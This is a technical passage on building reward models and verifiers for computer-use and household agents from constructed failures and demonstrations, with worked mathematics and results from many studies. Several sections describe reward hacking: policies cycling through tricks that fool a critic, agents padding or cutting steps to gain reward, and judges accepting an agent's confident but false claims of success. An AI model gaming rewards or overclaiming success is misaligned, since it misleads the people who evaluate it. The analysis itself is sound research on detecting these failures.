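For the recordings, Song and colleagues held out 200 unique task-solution pairs in each category. AgentNet and ScaleCUA have about one trajectory per task, so a new pair usually means a new task. But the same video could appear in training with its original instruction and in the test set with a mismatched one, unless the split kept both pairings on the same side.

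The risk is greater for agents' attempts. Before some unsolvable tasks were removed, the test had 200 attempts at ten OSWorld tasks, while the full dataset averages 64 attempts at each of 361 tasks. If Song and colleagues held out only the test attempts, about 44 others at each of those ten tasks would remain in the training data. They describe the test set as a held-out split but don't say that they excluded the ten tasks from training. The model card for lime-nlp's *ExeVRM* lists OSWorld among the training sources and mentions no exclusions.

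If ExeVRM's training tasks overlapped with the test tasks, it could have learned what a correct final screen looks like for those tasks. Its 82.5% accuracy on agents' attempts would then overstate its accuracy on new tasks, and it would have trailed Seed-2.0 Pro despite this advantage.

### Comparing sources of negatives directly

The best way to measure the value of constructed failures would be to keep the successes fixed and vary only the failures. Song and colleagues varied the video resolution and how they compressed the frames, but not the source of the failures.

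Wu and colleagues compared two sources of wrong actions for training critics that judge single actions. They paired the same 50,000 correct actions with either 50,000 of their rule-based errors or 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong. They then tested the resulting critics on 738 model-proposed actions labeled by human experts.

| Negatives in training | Accuracy | Correct actions accepted, compared with no training | Wrong actions accepted, compared with no training |
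|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 58.3% | – | – |
| Actions that GPT-4o judged wrong | 55.4% | 37 more | 58 more |
| Rule-based errors | 60.0% | 32 more | 19 more |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming F1 treats correct actions as the positive class. The rule-based errors gave better results than GPT-4o's judgments, and Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of negatives differed in label accuracy as well as source, so this result doesn't show that constructed mistakes are better than real ones. The gain over the untrained model was also only 13 actions out of 738. As with ExeVRM, it came from accepting more correct actions, and the critic became slightly worse at rejecting wrong ones.

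Wu and colleagues trained their final critic on all 310,000 of their examples, then used reinforcement learning on the same data to reward correct judgments. This critic did better, reaching 68.0% accuracy, and by the same calculation it accepted 58 fewer wrong actions than the untrained model. Constructed failures can therefore help a model reject real mistakes, at least for single actions, but the amount of data and the training method seem to matter a lot.

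Covering the mistakes a model actually makes may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared injected multiplication errors with 100 errors a model had made itself. Nearly all of the model's own errors appeared among the injected ones, but training on injected errors didn't teach models to correct themselves. This result may not apply to reward models, which judge another model's work rather than correct their own.

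A fair comparison for whole trajectories would need real failures with reliable human labels. Sun and colleagues needed 47 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, 50,000 trajectories would take about 39,000 hours. A comparison with 1,000 would take about 800 hours, which a well-funded laboratory could manage.

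## Training the scorer and knowing what it has learned

Once developers have examples of success and failure, they have to decide what the scorer reads and what it outputs. Both decisions affect what a high score means. The way developers made the failures also affects it, because a scorer can separate the two sets very well without learning to judge success at the task.

### Three kinds of output

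ARMAP's scorer returns a single number and learns from pairs of trajectories. A second option is to ask a language model whether the agent succeeded and read off the probability that its next word is "yes". *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a verifier for software agents that works this way. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw outputs for the two words, the probability is

$$D(x,\tau) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$$

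The difference $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$ is a single number, so this output is much like ARMAP's. The important change is that training gives each trajectory its own label instead of comparing two trajectories.

The third option is a written review that ends in a verdict. One prompt that Song and colleagues tested has the model give its reasons and then judge whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked side effects, how efficient it was, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. A person can check the reasons against the trajectory, but the verdict is coarse. If six of ten attempts are judged successful, best-of-n selection has to pick among the six at random.

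Asking for a rating helps only partly. In *Poolwise*, a study of reward models for chat responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) averaged ten ratings per response from each of two Claude models. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt, the averages still tied on 27% for one model and 36% for the other. With open models, they could weight each possible rating by its probability, which gives a finer score from one reading.

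### What the scorer learns at its optimum

Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the training trajectories for instruction $x$ are successes. As before, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of a trajectory among the successes and among the constructed failures. If the classifier outputs $D$ for trajectory $\tau$, that trajectory contributes this much to the average loss:

$$-\rho\, p_+(\tau \mid x) \log D \;-\; (1-\rho)\, p_-(\tau \mid x) \log(1-D)$$

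The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to $D$ is zero, which gives $\rho\, p_+/D = (1-\rho)\, p_-/(1-D)$. Rearranging and taking logs,

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{p_+(\tau \mid x)}{p_-(\tau \mid x)} + \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove the case where the classes are the same size and the last term is zero. If only a quarter of the examples are successes, the last term is $\log(1/3)$, or about $-1.1$, which lowers every probability without changing the ranking.

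The last term is constant only if $\rho$ is the same for every instruction. In the part of ExeVRM's data built from AgentNet and ScaleCUA recordings, the original instructions appear only with successes and the rewritten ones only with failures, so $\rho$ is always 1 or 0. A classifier could fit those labels from the instructions alone. Giving each instruction both a success and a failure removes this problem. ExeVRM's OSWorld data are closer to this, because many agents attempt each instruction, and any attempt can succeed or fail.

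For the pairwise loss, take two trajectories $a$ and $b$ for the same instruction. If developers draw successes and failures independently, the data contain $a$ as the success and $b$ as the failure in proportion to $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and the reverse in proportion to $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. At the optimum, the scorer's probability that $a$ is better equals the first quantity's share of the total, so

$$R(x,a) - R(x,b) = \log\frac{p_+(a \mid x)}{p_-(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_+(b \mid x)}{p_-(b \mid x)}$$

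The general solution is

$$R(x,\tau) = \log\frac{p_+(\tau \mid x)}{p_-(\tau \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of the instruction, because it cancels whenever the loss compares two attempts at the same task. The result is less exact when each failure is an edited copy of its partner, since the two are no longer independent. The scorer then only has to tell an original from its own copy.

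Statisticians use the same idea in noise contrastive estimation, which trains a model to separate real data from artificial noise. They choose noise whose density they can calculate, so they can recover the density of the real data. Nobody can calculate the density of constructed failures, so a trajectory reward model's score remains a ratio of the two densities.

Ma and Collins (2018) proved in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that ranking gives consistent estimates under weaker assumptions than classification. This is because a classifier must be flexible enough to fit a separate normalising constant for each input (*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). Ranking doesn't need to learn these constants, but it leaves a reward model's $c(x)$ undetermined.

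### Comparing scores across tasks

Suppose $c(x)$ is 5 for a shopping task and 0 for a calendar task. A bad purchase might score 4, while a good calendar change might score 2. Best-of-n selection would still work within each task, but a developer who kept every trajectory scoring above 3 would keep the bad purchase and discard the good calendar change.

The pairwise loss allows any $c(x)$, but the values that models learn can still be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models, three of them trained on pairs, to select the highest-scoring 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which removes $c(x)$ and keeps the ranking within each prompt. The subtraction made the selected responses less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale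 from 0 to 4. Two of the models trained on pairs had the largest drops, so their offsets must have contained some information about which prompts had good responses.

Training on absolute labels helps more reliably. In the same study, one version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned only the differences between ratings for the same prompt, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. The differences-only version ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%. But when each version chose the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the differences-only version's choices were rated 0.118 points lower. These were human ratings of chat responses, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agent trajectories.

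| Output | Attempts at one task | Attempts at different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number trained on pairs | Ranks them | The loss doesn't fix a common scale |
| Probability of "yes" | Ranks them | Comparable if the training labels are sound and the mix of successes is similar |
| Written verdict | Often ties | Comparable in principle, but coarse |

If developers only need to rank attempts at one task, either an absolute or a pairwise loss may work. Choudhury trained process reward models with each, using ALFWorld's own success signal, and the resulting agents did about equally well. The pairwise version had less data because it could use only states that the agent had visited more than once. The evidence is mixed, however, because ARMAP's pairwise loss did clearly better on ScienceWorld.

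Even when scores share a common scale, a threshold set on one dataset may not work on another. For five of the six models in *Poolwise*, including models trained on absolute ratings, a threshold that kept 30% of one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a related dataset.

*E-valuator* (2025) notes that developers often treat a verifier's score as a probability of success, with no guarantee of how often acting on it will be a mistake. It offers a way to limit how often the verifier flags successful trajectories as failures. This doesn't limit how often the verifier accepts failed trajectories as successes, which is usually the greater danger when a developer trains an agent on the scores.

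### An example in which the score measures the editing

Take the calendar task again, where the agent has to move a budget review to Thursday at 3 pm and invite Dana. Suppose a language model makes the failures by rewriting the agent's actions and notes, and its notes tend to be long-winded. It leaves many screenshots unchanged, so 40% of the failures still end on a screen that matches the instruction. All the figures here are invented:

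| Trait | Successes | Constructed failures | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen matches | 90% | 40% | +0.81 |
| Final screen doesn't match | 10% | 60% | −1.79 |
| Short notes | 90% | 20% | +1.50 |
| Long notes | 10% | 80% | −2.08 |

Each contribution is the log of the ratio of the first percentage to the second. If the two traits are independent within each class, the score is the sum of the contributions. A trajectory with the right final screen and long notes scores $0.81 - 2.08 = -1.27$, or a 22% probability of success. The scorer ranks it below a failed trajectory with the wrong screen and short notes, which scores $-1.79 + 1.50 = -0.29$, or 43%.

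A test on more examples of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. With equal numbers of successes and failures, this scorer would be right 86.5% of the time. A rule based only on the notes would be right 85% of the time, and one based only on the final screen 75%. Suppose a real agent writes long notes in half of its successes and half of its failures, and its final screens match as often as in the table. The scorer's accuracy would then drop to 62.5%, below the 75% it would get by using the final screen alone.

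The developer could fix this by having the same language model rewrite the notes in the successes. Long notes would then be equally common in both classes, so their contribution would be $\log 1 = 0$. The pairwise loss would not fix it, because that loss cancels only terms that are the same for both trajectories in a pair, such as $c(x)$, and the length of the notes differs between them.

### Tests for shortcuts

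Developers can check for this kind of problem before training a scorer by fitting a simple classifier to superficial traits and seeing how well it separates successes from failures. *DynaCF* (2026) lists traits that reward models are known to pick up, including length, formatting, expressions of confidence and stock phrases. For trajectories, the number of steps and whether there is a final "done" message belong on the list too. If the simple classifier does nearly as well as the full scorer, the failures are too easy to recognise.

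Another test is to hide the instruction from the scorer. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models for mathematics. A small Llama model averaged 24.8% on four sets of problems, and 35.2% when a reward model picked the best of eight solutions. The average was still 32.2% when the reward model was not given the question. When it was given a question from a different problem, the average fell to 24.0%, so selection no longer helped.

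Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution more on whether it is coherent than on whether it answers the question. That seems right for this case, but hiding the question is a weak test by itself, because a solution usually repeats the question's numbers and a reader can spot an arithmetic slip without knowing the problem. The poor result with the wrong question also shows that the model uses the question when it has one.

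Agents' trajectories also reveal their instructions, for example in a search box or in the agent's notes. A stricter test pairs each trajectory with one instruction that it fulfils and one that it doesn't, such as moving the review to Friday. With the instruction hidden, the two cases are identical, so no scorer can average better than 50%. Hiding the trajectory instead shows how well a scorer can do from the instruction's wording alone. For data like ExeVRM's recordings, accuracy well above 50% with the trajectory hidden would be a warning.

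Swapping instructions is most informative when the replacement is close to the original. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried random prompts, prompts with similar words or meaning, prompts of about the same length, and related prompts that ask for something else. They also used paraphrases, which should barely change the score.

Scorers trained on pairs need extra care here, because two instructions can have different values of $c(x)$. A score may drop after a swap for that reason alone. One way around this is to take two trajectories, $a$ and $b$, with their own instructions $x_a$ and $x_b$, and calculate

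$$\big[R(x_a, a) - R(x_a, b)\big] + \big[R(x_b, b) - R(x_b, a)\big]$$

Both offsets cancel. If the scorer gives $a$ a 3 and $b$ a 1 under either instruction, the total is $2 - 2 = 0$, as expected when the instruction has no effect on the scores. A clearly positive total shows that the scorer is using the instruction.

A scorer can pass these tests without being the best available. In *Poolwise*, the model that penalised wrong prompts most did not select the most helpful responses.

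It is better still to build the failures so that the shortcut isn't there. *CaRT* (2025) trains agents to recognise when they have enough information to stop asking questions. It pairs each dialogue in which the agent should stop with a version in which it shouldn't, and aims to change only whether the agent has the information it needs. In medical diagnosis, it replaces only the last question and answer, and looks for a replacement that brings the success rate below 30%. Measuring the success rate requires knowing the correct diagnosis, so the method wouldn't directly apply to tasks without a checker.

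### What should the scorer read?

The last screen takes little compute to process and is often sufficient for scoring. In the calendar task, it could show the review at the right time on Thursday, but it might not show whether Dana received an invitation or whether the agent deleted another meeting. The list of actions would help with both.

For the OSReward benchmark, Sun and colleagues removed different inputs from judges of computer-use agents. Removing all the text about the agent's steps lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. The loss was several times larger on websites, where the last few screenshots may no longer show what the agent typed. Each change to the images altered less than half as many verdicts.

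Removing the agent's stated reasoning while keeping its actions lowered the judges' accuracy by only 1.8 points but changed 11.6% of their verdicts. These figures imply that about 6.7% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right, so the reasoning misled the judges almost as often as it helped them. Sun and colleagues connect this with the judges' tendency to mark unfinished tasks as complete, since a judge that relies on the agent's account will accept a confident claim of success.

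Software verifiers have a similar weakness. *R2E-Gym* reports that verifiers that don't run the code depend heavily on the agent's thoughts, even though only the final patch determines whether the code works. In one example, a verifier accepted an incorrect fix to the mathematics library SymPy, and its attention was highest on the agent's thoughts. Attention is only suggestive evidence of what caused a verdict, but the experiments that varied the patch support the same conclusion.

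Including reasoning in the scorer's input is especially risky when the scorer is trained on demonstrations. People don't write down their thoughts as they click, so developers either leave the reasoning out or have a model add it afterwards. If the failures come from agents that write their own reasoning, the scorer can tell demonstrations from failures by writing style. Showing the scorer only the actions seems like the better default, though it slightly reduces accuracy.

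A demonstration can also be an input to the scorer. The verifier in *GSAR* (2026), a method for phone agents, compares the agent's result with an annotated screenshot of the completed task. Removing the screenshot, the annotations, or the action history lowered accuracy. The comparison is useful when the developer has a demonstration of the same task, but the developer won't have one for a new request.

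### Did video make ExeVRM better?

Song and colleagues argue that a full video is better than a few screenshots because ExeVRM, given video, was much more accurate than Qwen3-VL, the model it started from, given other inputs. On Mac and Windows recordings, ExeVRM reached 89.0% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached 78.2% with the first and last screenshots and a detailed text history, and 68.0% with the last screenshot and a short list of actions.

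The models in this comparison differ in training as well as input, because ExeVRM had been trained to judge trajectories and Qwen3-VL had not. The paper's main results include the untrained Qwen3-VL on video, so the two effects can be separated. But the published precision and recall imply that about 76% of the Mac and Windows examples and 46% of the Ubuntu examples in the screenshot comparison were successes, against 50% in the main results. The table therefore gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. The screenshot figures are calculated from the published ones.

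| Model and recordings | Untrained, first and last screenshots plus text | Untrained, video | Trained, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Ubuntu | 59 | 72.5 | 81.0 |
| 4B, Mac and Windows | 69 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| 8B, Ubuntu | 59 | 69.0 | 84.0 |
| 8B, Mac and Windows | 76 | 66.5 | 89.0 |

Without training, video did better than screenshots in three of the four cases and about 9 points worse in the other. On average it added about 5 points, while training added about 15, so most of ExeVRM's advantage over the screenshot judges comes from training.

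Even the 5 points are uncertain, because the prompts, the text and apparently the examples also differed. Such differences can have a large effect. When the untrained 8B model received every frame at a lower resolution, with another prompt, its balanced accuracy on the Ubuntu recordings was about 48%, no better than guessing and 21 points below its result on video. Resolution probably explains little of that gap, because training ExeVRM at the lower resolution reduced its overall result by only 3.2 points.

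Song and colleagues' other comparisons keep the training fixed. Long videos at full resolution don't fit in a GPU's memory, so ExeVRM discards parts of each frame in two ways. Spatial pruning removes large uniform areas, such as an empty background. Temporal pruning removes any patch that looks almost the same as the last one kept from that position. With the 4B model, accuracy was 77.6% with spatial pruning alone, 80.3% with temporal pruning alone and 80.1% with both. Spatial pruning may remove small details that decide the outcome, whereas temporal pruning keeps whatever changed. All of these versions used the whole video, so it remains unclear how well the same model would do if trained on the last screenshot and the list of actions.

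## Retraining the reward model on the agent's own attempts

A fixed set of negatives can become outdated as the agent learns. If every constructed failure for the calendar task leaves out Dana, an agent trained on the scores will learn to invite her. It may then set the wrong time, an error the reward model never learned to penalize.

Developers can instead alternate between training the reward model and training the agent. In each round, they retrain the reward model to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, train the agent on the new reward, and collect fresh attempts for the next round. The agent needs an environment to practise in, but nobody has to judge its attempts.

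### The game between reward and policy

This procedure is a game with the objective

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(h,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(h,a)]$$

where $r(h,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ after history $h$, and the two averages run over the steps of the expert $\pi_E$ and the learner $\pi$. Training the reward widens the gap between them, and training the policy narrows it. If no reward in the allowed set leaves a gap, the learner does as well as the expert under all of them, including the true reward if the set contains it.

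In round $i$, Choudhury chooses the reward and then the policy:

$$r_i = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{0:i-1}}[r], \qquad \pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]$$

The subscript $0{:}i-1$ means the negatives come from every earlier policy, not just the latest. Suppose the learner first fails to invite Dana, then invites her but sets the wrong time. If the reward model were retrained only on the latest attempts, every guest list in its training data would include Dana, so it could stop penalizing her absence, and the learner could return to its first mistake.

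RARO, the method in *Escaping the Verifier*, trains a language model to answer questions while a critic compares each answer with an expert's. Without a store of past answers, training fell into this kind of cycling, with the model rotating through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% on a set of maths problems when half of the critic's comparisons were drawn from the store, but 35.4% without the store, about the same as plain imitation (35.7%).

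There is also a theoretical reason to keep old attempts. Let $g_i(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[r]$ be the learner's shortfall in round $i$ under reward $r$. If $\pi_i$ is the best policy for $r_i$, then $g_i(r_i) \leq 0$. Now suppose that the sequence of rewards separates expert from learner almost as well, on average, as the best single reward chosen in hindsight, with a difference of at most $\epsilon_N$ after $N$ rounds. Then for every reward $r$ in the set,

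$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(r) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(r_i) + \epsilon_N \;\leq\; \epsilon_N$$

Training on everything collected so far, usually with some regularisation, is a standard way to shrink $\epsilon_N$. Under the true reward, the policies then fall short of the expert by at most $\epsilon_N$ on average, so at least one of them must be that good, although we can't tell which one from the inequality.

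### InversePRM step by step

Choudhury's method, InversePRM, learns a process reward from demonstrations. The game above uses a reward for a single step, but a developer wants the value $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$, which also counts what happens afterwards. Learning $r$ first and then working out $Q$ would add another training loop. InversePRM avoids this with an identity. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action, so

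$$r(h,a) = Q^{\pi}(h,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(h',a')\big]$$

where $h'$ is the history after the action takes effect. InversePRM trains one model, $Q_\phi$, and uses this difference wherever the game calls for a one-step reward. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest policy attempts tasks, and its steps join the negatives from earlier rounds. The expert's steps are the positives.
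2. For every step on both sides, the latest policy proposes a next action $a'$, which replaces whatever the expert or an older policy did next.
3. The model $Q_\phi$ learns to classify the steps as the expert's or the learner's.
4. The policy trains on $Q_\phi$.

The relabeling in step 2 is necessary because $Q^{\pi}$ measures how well things go if the current policy takes over. An expert who picks up a mug will go on to heat it, but the current policy might put it down again, which makes picking it up less valuable. Relabeling requires only a model call, since the proposed action doesn't have to be run in the environment.

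For step 3, write $\Delta = Q_\phi(h,a) - \gamma\, Q_\phi(h',a')$. With $\mathcal{D}^+$ for the expert's steps and $\mathcal{D}^-$ for the learner's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big]$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which must be a mistake, because it would raise the scores of the learner's steps. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, and the model gives 3 to the expert's action of picking up the mug and 1.5 to the policy's next action. The difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the learner opens the wrong cabinet, and the model gives 1 to that action and 1.5 to the next, the difference is −0.5 and the loss is 0.47.

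The policy update in step 4 is

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_i(h,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy moves from the previous one. For a given history, the solution multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{Q_i(h,a)/\beta}$ and rescales. Say the old policy chose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and $Q_i$ rates B higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the new policy chooses B 23% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it chooses B 86% of the time. Choudhury measures the distance from the previous round's policy, not the original one, because $Q_i$ learned from the previous policy's attempts and is less accurate on very different behaviour. In practice, the policy proposes pairs of actions, $Q_i$ ranks them, and training makes the better one more likely.

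### Results in ALFWorld

The expert in Choudhury's experiment was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from GPT-4o's feedback. It supplied 10,000 demonstrations of household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The table compares the 3-billion-parameter learner with imitation of the same demonstrations, and with a version of the method that used ALFWorld's success signal and 70,000 attempts in place of demonstrations.

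| Policy | Success on 134 unseen games |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.4% |
| Starting policy | 64.9% |
| Success signal, one round | 73.9% |
| Success signal, two rounds | 85.8% |
| InversePRM, one round | 82.8% |
| InversePRM, two rounds | 86.6% |
| Expert | 91.0% |

InversePRM solved about 31 more games than imitation. Choudhury attributes this to practice in the environment, which lets the agent learn to correct its mistakes. InversePRM used about 10,000 attempts, whereas imitation needs none. Almost all of the remaining gap to the expert was in tasks with two objects, where InversePRM succeeded 64.7% of the time and the expert 94.1%.

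Training on the reward also helped much more than using it to select actions. Using the first round's reward model to choose among the starting policy's candidate actions raised success only from 64.9% to 69.0%.

Besides supplying a reward, the demonstrations may have helped by letting the policy practise in situations that an expert reaches. In a separate experiment with the success signal, Choudhury drew half of the situations for policy training from the expert's trajectories and changed nothing else. First-round success rose from 73.9% to about 82%, close to what InversePRM achieved. It is unclear how much InversePRM's own policy training benefited in this way.

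### Which round's policy should a developer keep?

InversePRM's algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation data. This is easy in ALFWorld because the game reports which attempts succeeded. "Without outcome labels" therefore applies only to training the reward model, not to choosing the final policy in Choudhury's procedure. RARO also keeps the checkpoint with the best validation result, and uses an exact verifier for its maths tasks.

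A developer without a checker could ask people to judge each policy's attempts. The two InversePRM rounds differ by 3.8 points, but the standard error of that difference on 134 games is about 4.4 points, so even perfect labels would leave the choice between them uncertain. OSReward's labels for computer-use tasks took 47 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, judging 134 attempts by each of two policies would take about 210 hours.

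The learned score is a poor substitute for measuring true success, because each round has a different reward model, whose scores may not be on the same scale, and the policy has been trained to raise them. Choudhury also saw true success fall while a learned score kept rising. Comparing policies by the probability they assign to held-out demonstrations would avoid this problem, but would penalise a policy that has found another valid route.

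The developer could also fix the number of rounds in advance. That would have worked in ALFWorld, where the last policy was the best, but it worked less well for StepAgent, an earlier method that got worse when trained for too long.

### StepAgent compares one action at a time

*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) presents StepAgent, which cuts each demonstration after every action and has the policy choose the next action from the history up to that point. A discriminator $D(h,a)$ learns to distinguish the expert's action from the policy's, and the policy trains on the reward $\log D(h,a)$. The cycle then repeats with the improved policy.

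StepAgent doesn't have to carry out any actions during training, so it needs no environment and can process all the steps in parallel. But the learner never trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. After a wrong click, the next training example still starts from the expert's screen.

Deng and colleagues tested StepAgent on seven benchmarks. The table shows results on five of them for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Mind2Web measures whether an agent picks the right element on a web page, and HotpotQA contains questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles.

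| Training | WebShop | Mind2Web | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.6 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 67.8 | 33.0 |
| Direct preference for the expert's action | 67.2 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 38.1 |
| Discriminator | 67.6 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 37.8 |
| Discriminator and final reward | 68.0 | 56.4 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 38.9 |

The discriminator beat imitation by 5 to 10 points, but training the policy directly to prefer the expert's actions to its own, without a reward model, did almost as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from contrasting the learner's actions with the expert's rather than from learning an explicit reward. Adding the environment's final reward raised scores by at most 1.1 points, which is encouraging for tasks that have no such reward. HotpotQA is a weaker test of learning without a checker, because Deng and colleagues kept only the GPT-4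 demonstrations whose answers exactly matched the correct ones.

On WebShop, the discriminator version improved for seven rounds and then declined. Deng and colleagues suggest that once the learner acts much like the expert, the positives and negatives are too similar to provide a useful training signal.

StepAgent's fixed histories prevent the agent from gaining reward by changing the number of steps, but its choice of $\log D$ would need more care if the agent acted freely. Chirra and colleagues compare several ways of turning a discriminator's output into a reward. If $D$ is 0.5 at every step, $\log D$ gives −0.69 per step, while another common choice, $-\log(1-D)$, gives +0.69. Over 20 extra steps these add up to about −14 or +14, so whatever the task, an agent could gain by quitting early under the first or by taking unnecessary steps under the second.

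### When the learner's successes count as failures

Retraining labels all of the learner's attempts as negative examples, including those that succeed. Valid alternatives therefore get low scores, as they do when developers label sampled actions by matching them to a demonstration. For example, if 5% of the expert's demonstrations but 60% of the learner's attempts succeed by dragging the calendar event to Thursday, the best classifier gives an attempt that uses dragging only an 8% probability of being the expert's. Retraining then pushes the learner away from a method that works.

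The harm is smaller if the learner succeeds in exactly the expert's way. When a share $q$ of the negatives are such successes, the best classifier scores a success at $1/(1+q)$, which is 53% even at $q = 0.9$, and scores a failure that the expert never commits at 0, so the ranking is still correct. However, the classifier can reduce its loss on those successes further only by using accidental differences, such as the order in which the agent fills in two fields. Keeping earlier attempts helps here too, because the learner's early failures stay in the data.

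Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this harm in BabyAI, a simple grid world with instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminator took the instruction and the whole trajectory as input, and rewarded the agent once, at the end. As a diagnostic, they used the environment's true reward to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples, without giving that reward to the agent. The table gives success rates with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations, depending on the task.

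| Training | Go to an object | Find an object by location | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| All attempts as negatives | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Successes removed | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Attempts with wrong instructions | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

With every attempt counted as a negative, the game did no better than imitation. Removing the successes nearly solved two of the three tasks.

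InversePRM did well without any such correction, although most of its negatives probably came from successful attempts, since its starting policy already solved 64.9% of the unseen games. Perhaps ALFWorld offers few good routes, so the learner's successes resembled the expert's and roughly cancelled out, leaving wasted steps and mistakes as the main difference. Training also lasted two rounds with a KL limit, which left little time for the reward to drive the policy away from other routes. Office software and websites usually offer more ways to do a task, so the ALFWorld result may not carry over to them. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that adversarial methods can copy a teacher so closely that they force a trajectory unsuited to the situation.

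### Correcting the labels without a checker

The correction in the last row of the table needs no checker. Żołna and colleagues pair each of the learner's trajectories with a random instruction from another task, which the trajectory almost certainly didn't fulfil. They also train a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, and average the two discriminators' rewards.

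The source of the mismatched trajectories matters. On the hardest task, with all 250,000 demonstrations and no second discriminator, the agent reached 99.1% when these trajectories were its own but only 53.1% when they were the expert's. Żołna and colleagues suspect that in the second case the agent exploited a reward model that had never been trained on behaviour like the agent's.

But most random pairings are easy to reject, and they leave out much of the useful information in the learner's failures. If the agent moves the budget review to the wrong time, pairing with an unrelated instruction gives the reward model no example of a wrong time. Random pairings are more likely to produce close mismatches in BabyAI, where many instructions concern similar objects in the same room.

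*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the learner's attempts as a mixture of successes and failures with unknown labels. If a share $\eta$ of them succeeded, and these successes look like the expert's, the average loss on the failures alone is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\ell] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ell]}{1-\eta}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for classifying a trajectory as a failure. The subtraction removes the successes' expected contribution without identifying any of them. It doesn't rescue the learner that drags the event, because the expert's demonstrations contain few drags to subtract. The developer also has to estimate $\eta$, which is the agent's success rate and changes every round.

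Another option is to leave the learner's highest-scoring behaviour out of the negative examples, assuming it is probably right. Żołna and colleagues attribute this to a 2019 method called AGILE. But this approach also leaves out failures that the reward model wrongly scores highly, which are the most important ones to train it on.

RARO deals with the problem by allowing ties. Its critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for choosing the wrong one, and an intermediate amount for declaring a tie. If that amount is 0.55, the critic does better by declaring a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy also receives part of the reward for a tie, so the reward for an answer as good as the expert's no longer depends on a random guess by the critic. Removing ties lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 41.3% to 38.6%. But if the critic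 can recognise the expert's style 60% of the time, it has a higher expected reward from choosing an answer than from declaring a tie, so a correct answer in a different style can still lose.

RARO came closest to matching training with a verifier on Countdown, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, where it scored 54.4% and training with a verifier scored 57.7%. On the maths problems, where checking an answer can mean solving the problem again, a model of the same size scored 41.3% with RARO and 50.9% with a verifier. Many agent tasks are closer to the maths problems in how hard they are to check.

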